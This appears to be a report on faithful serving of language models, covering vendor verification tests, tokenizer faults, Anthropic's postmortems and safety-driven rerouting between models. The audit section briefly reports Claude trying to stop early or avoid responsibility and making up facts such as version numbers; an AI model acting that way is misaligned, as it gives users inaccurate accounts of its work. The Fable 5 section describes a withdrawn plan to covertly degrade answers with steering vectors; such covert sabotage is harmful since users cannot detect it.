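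Schema accuracy was still only 76 per cent. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools, such as an image generator, that had appeared earlier in a conversation but were no longer available. The model can make this mistake on any server. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer, which blocks tokens that would name a tool missing from the request, but vLLM had no equivalent.

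Moonshot's score of 100 per cent therefore depends partly on software that it had not released with the weights. Together and AtlasCloud may have been running the public software without such a filter, which would explain why their schema accuracy for K2-0905 was nearly the same as that of unmodified vLLM and SGLang. Moonshot advises providers to add a filter.

### The same text as different tokens

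Both the tokenizer and the template are files, and publishers often correct them after a release. A tokenizer first splits text into pieces according to a rule, then breaks each piece into tokens from its vocabulary. *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a discussion on Hugging Face, compares two versions of the tokenizer for Mistral-Nemo, one of which used an old splitting rule. They encoded the text ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION" as follows:

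| Splitting rule | Tokens | Numbers the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Newer | .wizards / .NOT / .RELEASE / .APPLICATION | 28804, 123144, 78962, 91615 |
| Older | . / w / izards / . / NOT / . / RE / LEASE / . / APPL / ICATION | 1046, 1119, 24591 and eight more |

Both token sequences decode to exactly the same text, so a person reading the prompt can't see the difference, but an unfamiliar sequence can change the model's predictions. Such faults sometimes affect only a small part of a prompt. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* corrected the splitting rule for another of the company's models, and the company estimated that the fault had affected fewer than 1 per cent of tokens.

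Kimi K2's files changed several times. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* records that Moonshot updated the tokenizer on 16 July 2025 to allow several tool calls at once, and that a correction to the system prompt followed two days later. In November, K2 Thinking needed a similar correction because its default system prompt was missing from the start of conversations. A provider that never updated its release-day files would send the model incorrect prompts even though its weights were correct. Moonshot gives outdated files as one reason providers fail its test.

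When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it supplied the prompt format as a Python program and left out the standard template file. Unsloth published a substitute template within hours. A user compared the template with Moonshot's program and found that they produced identical text for 419 of 824 conversations without tools, but for none of the 1,176 with tools.

Some differences affected only spacing and field order, but one could give the model false information. If the model calls tools for the weather and the time, and the time arrives first, Moonshot's program puts the results back in the order of the requests. The substitute reordered the labels but not the results, so the model would receive "14:00" labeled as the weather. The same user offered Moonshot AI a template that matched its program on 24,000 random conversations. That template can't unpack tool arguments that arrive as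 a single string, which is how OpenAI's API returns them.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier of 2026

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that incorrect sampling settings also caused problems, accounting for a significant share of the unexpectedly low benchmark scores that users of K2 Thinking had often reported. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode in its own API. It also began checking that customers sent the model's earlier thinking back with each request. But other providers' scores still differed from its own, so in 2026 it released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6.

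| Check | What it is meant to catch | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Endpoints that don't enforce the required settings, such as temperature and top-p | Pass required |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | Basic faults in image handling, within five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro, questions about varied images | Faults in how the server prepares images for the model | 78.8 |
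| AIME 2025, with very long replies | KV cache bugs and damage from quantization that short tests miss | 98.4 |
| Tool calls, from the earlier verifier | Calls at the wrong time or with the wrong structure | Published separately |
| SWE-Bench, software engineering | Failures over a full coding task | None given |

An endpoint must pass the first check before the others begin. Moonshot kept its SWE-Bench test private because the test depends on a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code.

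The evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each, or about 240 chip-hours. A provider can do that before a launch, but few customers could do it regularly. The AIME part alone requires 960 replies of up to 98,304 tokens each, or up to 94 million output tokens in total.

Moonshot gives providers early access to test models so they can find faults before customers do, and works with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers on fixes. It also promised a public leaderboard to put pressure on providers that neglect accuracy. NVIDIA has used the verifier on its version of Kimi K2.5. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports that Fireworks matched Moonshot's API on the verifier.

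### A test written by a competitor

Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it competes with every provider it tests, and it defines its own endpoint as the standard. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, which also serves as marketing, presents the verifier as a way to choose a provider, then cites a test by Andon Labs as independent confirmation that the official API gives "a major performance boost" on tool calls.

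The published results don't look like an attempt to drive customers away from competitors. Four competitors had perfect schema accuracy for K2-0905 and passed on trigger similarity, and one of them, Fireworks, did so for both models. Moonshot published the code and half of the tool-call requests, so a provider that disputes its score can repeat much of the test. The vLLM engineer did this and found faults. Moonshot's repairs helped every competitor that uses vLLM.

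A stronger objection to the test is that a provider could lose points for running exactly what Moonshot had published, because the Enforcer and the renaming of old identifiers were part of Moonshot's API but not of the released model.

The required sampling settings are also partly a product decision. Fireworks uses Moonshot's recommended values by default but lets customers change them, because developers expect to be able to. A customer who chooses a temperature of 0.3 is still using the same model, and an endpoint shouldn't fail a test of faithful serving for allowing this.

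Fireworks also points out that the tool-call test for K2.5 runs only with thinking switched off. It saw unstable replies when customers combined thinking with tools, and believes the model itself is the cause. If so, Moonshot's test misses a weakness in its model, although a provider naturally prefers that explanation to a fault in its own software. Fireworks had found one such fault, in which the template wrote the word "None" into the prompt when some customers' software sent an empty value for the model's earlier thinking.

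An outside tester can avoid the conflict of interest by running the published weights itself. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes a reference run of this kind for each model and lists the chips, software version, precision, parsers and main settings. Each endpoint's score is expressed as a percentage of the reference score, and the endpoint counts as different only if the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 100 per cent. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it. For GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, the endpoints with the tightest limits on reply length got half the reference score or less on hard questions because they cut off replies before the model had finished its reasoning.

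The tester still has to decide what a correct installation is. For Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to apply a fix to the tool-call parser in its own reference installation before testing providers against it. But it publishes the configuration, so a provider can copy it and check the result, which is not possible with the private parts of Moonshot's API. Artificial Analysis now lists a similar reference for Kimi K3, running on eight NVIDIA B300 chips.

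## Two Claude postmortems on faulty servers and lost context

In April 2024, customers complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Claude is a closed model, so they had to rely on what Anthropic told them. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran exactly the same software, and that he saw nowhere that "drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

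Anthropic has since described two periods in which Claude did get worse. It traced the first, in 2025, to server faults and the second, in 2026, to changes in Claude Code, the program many developers use to work with the model.

### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic sells Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in late August.

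| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began 4 September and reached every platform by 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters from TPU servers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Not given |

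The routing fault began when Anthropic's software sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The problem affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the previous one. One developer could therefore get poor replies for a whole session while a colleague noticed nothing, which helps explain why the complaints seemed contradictory.

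The faults rarely affected customers on other platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI, and the other two faults affected neither platform. A customer who sent the same prompts to Anthropic's API and to Vertex AI in late August could have compared the API's responses with a nearly fault-free reference.

Anthropic didn't explain why servers built for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that they ran a differently trained version of the model, which would mean that some customers who requested Sonnet 4 got a different checkpoint. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a discussion thread about the announcement, a reader called cyanf suggested that the servers may instead have compressed or discarded parts of the KV cache, or used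 a form of attention that needs less compute. In that case, those customers got the same weights with different serving settings.

The stray characters were much easier to recognise. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the text. An English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys new software.

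### How approximate top-k lost the best token

Anthropic samples with top-p, usually at 0.99 or 0.999, so its servers have to rank tokens by probability before choosing one. An exact ranking is slow because the model is spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used approximate top-k, a faster operation that finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable ones. These mistakes are normally harmless because the server rarely picks those tokens.

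The fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The cause was mixed precision. Claude computes its token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32, and Google's compiler, XLA, converts some operations to FP32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on which token was most probable could disagree.

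A mismatch in precision can make a server discard the most likely token. Suppose, as a simplified example, that this token has a probability of 0.7000 in FP32, for which the nearest BF16 number is 0.6992. One operation records the maximum probability as 0.7000. Another keeps only tokens that reach this maximum, but it reads the BF16 value, so it discards the token.

Anthropic added a workaround in 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing the rewrite had fixed the underlying cause. Removing the workaround exposed a separate fault that it had accidentally hidden in the approximate top-k operation. At certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

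Dropping the most probable token changes the output distribution far more than ordinary rounding does. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the server drops the first, the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The total variation distance from the original distribution is 0.70.

The fault was still hard to find because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The result also depended on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. It then found that exact top-k had a much smaller performance penalty than before, so it switched to that method and moved more of the calculation to FP32. The fix slightly changed which tokens fall within the top-p limit, and Anthropic said some customers might benefit from adjusting top-p.

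### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

A fault that affects few requests barely changes a benchmark score. Suppose Anthropic had run 500 questions through its public service when 0.8 per cent of requests were going to the wrong servers. About four would have been affected, and even if Claude had failed all of them, the score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, so grading only the final answer could miss them.

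User complaints were the better signal, but Anthropic struggled to interpret them. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that customers haven't submitted as feedback. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

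On 9 September, Anthropic's incident page *Model output quality* (2025) described two bugs and said that the one in Sonnet 4 had affected "a small percentage" of requests, with the impact increasing from 29 August. The 16 per cent figure appeared in the postmortem eight days later.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems, where a routing fault can show up. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought this relied too heavily on evaluations. Hearn noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer, and said the published test for the compiler fault only printed its results. The criticism seems right for top-k, where the correct answer is known in advance. A test that fed in fixed probabilities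 and checked that the largest one survived could have caught the fault, but only if it covered the batch sizes that triggered it.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second period of complaints concerned software on the customer's side of the API. Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, assembles each request and sends it to Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) lists three changes to Claude Code, two of which also involved settings that the program sent to the API. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but Anthropic found no fault in the API or the servers behind it.

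| Change | In force in 2026 | Models | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits in internal tests; no score published |
| Earlier thinking cleared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool; no score published |
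| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. A dialog in Claude Code announced the change, and users could switch back with a command, but most kept the new default. Some users didn't notice the change. On Hacker News, the user richardjennings described learning of it only when output quality "nosedived", and losing perhaps a day of work. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

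The postmortem dates the reversal to 7 April and says all users now get high effort or above by default. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) has an entry for that day, but it lists the return to high effort only for customers who use API keys, other cloud platforms, or Team and Enterprise plans. It doesn't mention individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, who may have waited longer.

The instruction to write less was part of the system prompt, the text that Claude Code puts before every conversation. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed the 3 per cent drop,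 which doesn't mean that all coding work got 3 per cent worse.

Fixing the model name, or even the exact checkpoint, would not have protected a customer from any of these changes. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints had a real basis but that the models themselves were not to blame. A developer who uses Claude only through Claude Code cannot easily tell whether a problem comes from the model or the program, because the program determines most of the model's input.

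### How Claude Code lost its earlier thinking

During a task, Claude Code normally keeps Claude's thinking in the conversation and sends it back with each new request. Suppose Claude decides not to edit a file because another program depends on it. If the thinking that contains this reason is removed, then ten steps later Claude can see only that it left the file alone, and may edit it.

Resending a long conversation is affordable because Anthropic caches the results of processing it. After a period of inactivity, the servers delete those results to make room for other customers, and they must process the entire conversation again when the next message arrives. In an extreme case, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said, a user might return to a 900,000-token conversation and use up a large part of their allowance with one message (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality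 Complaints*, 2026).

Anthropic planned to shorten such conversations only once. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would tell the API to keep only the latest block of thinking, then go back to sending everything. A bug made Claude Code repeat the instruction on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. The repeated deletions also changed the start of each request, so the cache no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

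The bug passed code reviews by people and software, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, so finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the code that had introduced the bug, Opus 4.6 missed it, but Opus 4.7 found it once it had access to the relevant repositories.

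### Context truncation in other software

Claude Code's bug was an unusual case of context truncation, in which software removes part of a conversation before the model reads it. Software usually removes the oldest messages because the text exceeds a length limit. Claude Code instead removed the model's thinking and kept the messages, to save time and computation, even when everything would have fit.

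The client program, the provider's server or the chat template can remove parts of the conversation. DeepSeek documents what its V4 template removes, but Claude Code users had no such notice. Their screens still showed the full conversation, so they had no reason to suspect that the model was reading less of it.

A default setting in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, can have a similar effect. According to Ollama's *Context length* page, the default context limit depends on the computer's graphics memory: 4k tokens below 24 GiB, 32k between 24 and 48 GiB, and 256k above that. On the same page, Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for coding tools and agents, about 16 times the default on a machine with less than 24 GiB.

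When a conversation is too long, Ollama removes the oldest messages, keeps the system messages where it can, and answers from what remains. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* explains that Ollama returns no error and records the removal only in a debugging log, which is off by default. In *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*, giocomai documented a case in which Ollama cut a prompt of 8,923 tokens to the then default of 2,048, discarding 77 per cent of it. Autodidacts describes a text-recognition model that returned empty output at a default of 4,096 tokens and text with some errors at 10,240.

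An error message would be better than silent removal, because the user could then shorten the text or raise the limit. If an endpoint reports how many prompt tokens it processed, customers can compare that number with their own count. This comparison works less well for Claude Code, because the program assembles the prompt and the user doesn't know how long it should be.

### The audit of 6,852 sessions

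Before Anthropic published its findings, one heavy user tried to measure the decline. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files from four software projects, dated between 30 January and 1 April 2026 and containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude wrote the report from these logs. InfoQ credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, who published it on GitHub.

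| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The report also estimated how much Claude had been thinking. Claude Code stopped storing the text of Claude's thinking in early March, but each thinking block still had a signature, and in earlier logs the signature's length had a correlation of 0.97 with the text's length. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, and was about 600 after 12 March.

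The report blamed a setting that hides thinking. Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the setting changes what users see but not the thinking. He instead suggested the lower default effort and adaptive thinking as causes. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model control how long it thinks, had become the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6.

The dates only partly support InfoQ's finding that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with the three causes in the postmortem. The logs end two weeks before Anthropic added the instruction to write less, and they overlap with the bug that cleared thinking only in the last week of March and on 1 April. Of the three causes, only the lower effort setting could have affected most of the degraded period. It may well have contributed to the rise in interruptions and careless edits after 4 March, but it can't explain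 the earlier decline. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and most of the estimated drop in thinking came before March.

Adaptive thinking fits those earlier dates better, and some direct evidence supports it. In a later reply, bcherny reported on five conversations, all at high effort, that another user had submitted. Claude had produced no thinking on the turns where it made up facts, such as an API version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny advised switching adaptive thinking off, but the same user tried this and still reported poor results. The postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause.

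The audit has weaknesses of its own. Its percentages imply that the good period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 from 8 to 23 March. The good period also began before the date Cherny gives for Opus 4.6 becoming available, so the comparison may partly be between two models. In early March the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running ten or more, across more projects, which could by itself have led to more interruptions. According to the report, a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so the earlier zero is little evidence that the behaviour was absent.

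### Whether Anthropic reduced quality on purpose

Many customers suspected that the drop in quality was deliberate rather than caused by bugs. Midwest Frontier AI describes the accusation, known as "stealth quantization", that Anthropic and other companies serve cheaper versions of a model under the same name at busy times. Anthropic denied this in the 2025 postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In April 2026 it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models.

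Customers relied mainly on their own experience, which was good evidence that something had gone wrong. In both years, they noticed a real decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. They had much less evidence about the cause. The audit tested whether quality depends on the time of day and got mixed results. Before 8 March, estimated thinking was about 10 per cent longer outside US working hours, and afterwards it was about 18 per cent shorter. The report presented the larger swings between hours as a sign that Anthropic was rationing computation. They could equally reflect different kinds of work at different hours, and the highest hourly figure came from just 13 blocks of thinking.

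Anthropic gave dates, mechanisms and, for the top-k fault, code that reproduced the error. These details make its explanation credible, and neither case produced evidence of secret quantization. But outsiders can't inspect the servers, and the company published no data on quality by hour or load.

The top-k fault occurred only at certain batch sizes, which vary with traffic. Customers who thought Claude got worse at particular times of day could therefore have been right in August 2025, even if nobody at Anthropic had decided to save money at those times.

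Distrust was greater in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, that a senior AI executive at AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic told Fortune that computing capacity was a constraint across the industry, which gave critics a plausible motive to attribute to the company. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had cleared old thinking to cut its own costs and that "latency" was an excuse. The cost mentioned in Anthropic's account is what users pay to resume a session. It is hard to tell whether the company meant to cut its own costs or its users', because using fewer tokens saves money for both.

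The lower effort setting is the weak point in Anthropic's denial. The company chose it deliberately, after its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence, and Cherny described it as a balance between intelligence, speed and cost. Anthropic told users about the change and let them reverse it, which makes it very different from secret quantization. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models can be true only if "models" means the weights and servers, and not the default settings of the product people were paying for.

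## Requests answered by a different model at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic's misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests in 2025 was an accident. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek deliberately sent requests for one model to a different model, or announced that they would. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to limit dangerous uses of their strongest models, while DeepSeek wanted to retire an older model.

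### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its policy for severe risks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and would also use classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to look for suspicious activity. The announcement warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". In Codex, their requests could go to a different model. According to *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026), ThreatCluster's summary of OpenAI's safety page, high-risk requests went to the less capable GPT-5.2.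 Security professionals could apply for trusted access to keep using GPT-5.3-Codex.

On 12 February, a Codex subscriber noticed that the model had suddenly become much slower and felt different from that morning. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and posted a log entry on Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The entry showed a completed response whose "model" field contained "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". OpenAI's server had reported the substitution accurately, but in a field few users would have checked.

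Some of the rerouting was a mistake. In a discussion started by usefulposter, the commenter connorshinn wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. But the thread with the log entry includes a later report that the rerouting had returned, even though the user had verified their identity. OpenAI had expected some false positives while it adjusted its classifiers, because the same request can be innocent or malicious. It gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner or an attacker.

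OpenAI then said it planned to notify users throughout Codex when this happened, with a link to the verification page, according to a post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum. In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) still advised users to send a harmless test command and read the model field in the result. This test would detect rerouting if OpenAI had rerouted the whole account for a time, but not if it rerouted only risky requests, because the harmless command would go to the normal model.

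OpenAI treated API customers differently. According to a rule quoted in the same forum thread, it could temporarily revoke their access to GPT-5.3-Codex if suspicious activity exceeded a threshold. Their requests would then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the same approach for newer models. If a customer gives each of its own users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. Suspension is a harsh penalty for a false positive, but customers who receive an error know that the model they requested did not answer.

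OpenAI has since moved closer to asking users before switching models. With GPT-5.6, a later model, it may tell the user that a request needs additional safety checks and offer a retry on a faster, possibly less capable model.

### One set of weights under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software. Fable 5 went on general sale with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train another model).

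When one of these classifiers flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer in place of Fable 5. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Opus 4.8 also costs half as much as Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release.

Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately broad. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, that the fallback covered every topic related to biology and cybersecurity so that Anthropic could release the model sooner for everything else. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Someone who read only those scores would conclude that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were very different models.

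### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic's original system card also described a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling the user. The card named three possible methods.

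The simplest was to modify the prompt, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees.

Another was to use a steering vector, a list of numbers that the server adds to the model's activations as it computes a reply. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the server replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets the strength of the push. Researchers often find v by comparing a model's average activations on two kinds of text. With a suitable v, the same weights can produce less helpful answers.

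The last method was parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a common version, the server uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they add only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many.

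Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30 per cent of their requests would have received weakened answers. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be.

Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, although it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing this rule technically would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it. Secrecy may also have made the safeguard harder to evade, because users who see a refusal know to try different wording.

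Objections began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would advance the frontier and widen the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the policy's effect on scientists who use machine learning to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

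Neyshabur's objection depends on how accurate the classifier is. Anthropic said it was narrow and would not affect most AI research, but now acknowledges in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier. The secrecy made any such mistake worse, because a researcher who got poor advice from Fable 5 about a failing training run couldn't tell whether the problem was too hard, the model had made an ordinary error, or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

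A day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had struck the wrong balance. The change addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, because Anthropic still restricts what other developers can do with the model.

### The revised rule for apps and the API

The system card that Anthropic revised on 11 June treats frontier AI development like the other restricted subjects. What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer reached the model:

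- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes automatically to the latest Opus model, and the app tells the user which model answered.
- In the Messages API, which developers use to build their own software, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can retry it themselves or ask Anthropic to do so.
- In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and customers can't turn it off. The software records an event each time.

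According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, API refusals now include a category, which is "frontier_llm" for AI development. The launch-day guide had listed only three categories, for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, so a developer who followed it would have found no sign of the hidden safeguard. If a fallback model answers, the reply's model field gives its name, and the usage record lists every model tried.

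A single reply can come from two models. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through streaming an answer to the customer, Opus can continue from the text already shown. A marker in the reply shows where Opus took over.

Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic remembers this for about an hour and can send later requests straight to the fallback model. These replies have no takeover marker because Fable 5 never processed the request, so a developer has to check the model field or the usage record to see which model answered. Bricken and colleagues warned that statistics based on the requested model would be wrong whenever a fallback occurred.

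Customers pay the rate of the model that ran, so a successful fallback to Opus 4.8 costs less per token than an answer from Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September 2026 it was charging for such refusals in three categories, including biology and frontier AI development, to discourage people from probing the safeguards at scale. It chose categories in which it had measured few false positives, but a researcher flagged by mistake may still pay Fable 5's price for an empty reply.

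### DeepSeek's plan for V4 Pro

On 9 September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would send every request for V4 Pro, dangerous or not, to the new V4.1 Flash, at Flash's price, until it released V4.1 Pro. The next day it set 14 September as the date for the change. *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026) reproduces the message in which the company told customers that V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics".

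The planned redirection of V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash never took effect. On 11 September, DeepSeek announced that it would keep V4 Pro available, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) confirms that the company reversed its decision "in response to user demand" and left the billing unchanged. The English release note for V4.1 Flash still contains the abandoned plan, so a customer who reads only that page would wrongly think V4 Pro requests go to Flash.

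Customers would have saved money because V4.1 Flash was cheaper than V4 Pro. At peak times, a million output tokens cost 8 yuan on V4.1 Flash and 27 yuan on V4 Pro, and a million new input tokens cost 2 yuan on V4.1 Flash and 9 yuan on V4 Pro. The price of an agent task with a million cached input tokens, 100,000 new ones and 20,000 output tokens would have fallen from 1.74 yuan to 0.40 yuan.

The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), written before the reversal, credits DeepSeek with giving notice and keeping customers' software running. It also reports why some developers objected. One had validated a workflow on V4 Pro and didn't want to test V4.1 Flash in production. Another, who runs education software, has to repeat a content-safety review whenever the model changes, because each version follows safety instructions differently.

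DeepSeek's own scores also contradict its statement that Flash was better on every important measure. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of difficult academic questions.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro, August 2026 | V4.1 Flash, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, without tools | 42.7 | 36.8 (39.1 on text-only questions) |
| HLE, with tools | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| CyberGym | 83.3 | 88.1 |
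| Agents' Last Exam | 25.7 | 31.8 |

Flash beat V4 Pro on all the tests of agents and tool use, but V4 Pro did better on academic questions without tools. A customer who used V4 Pro for such questions had a reason to keep it, even at more than three times the price.

DeepSeek did go through with the less prominent redirection of V4 Flash, only six weeks after that model's official release.

### Dated names and names that move

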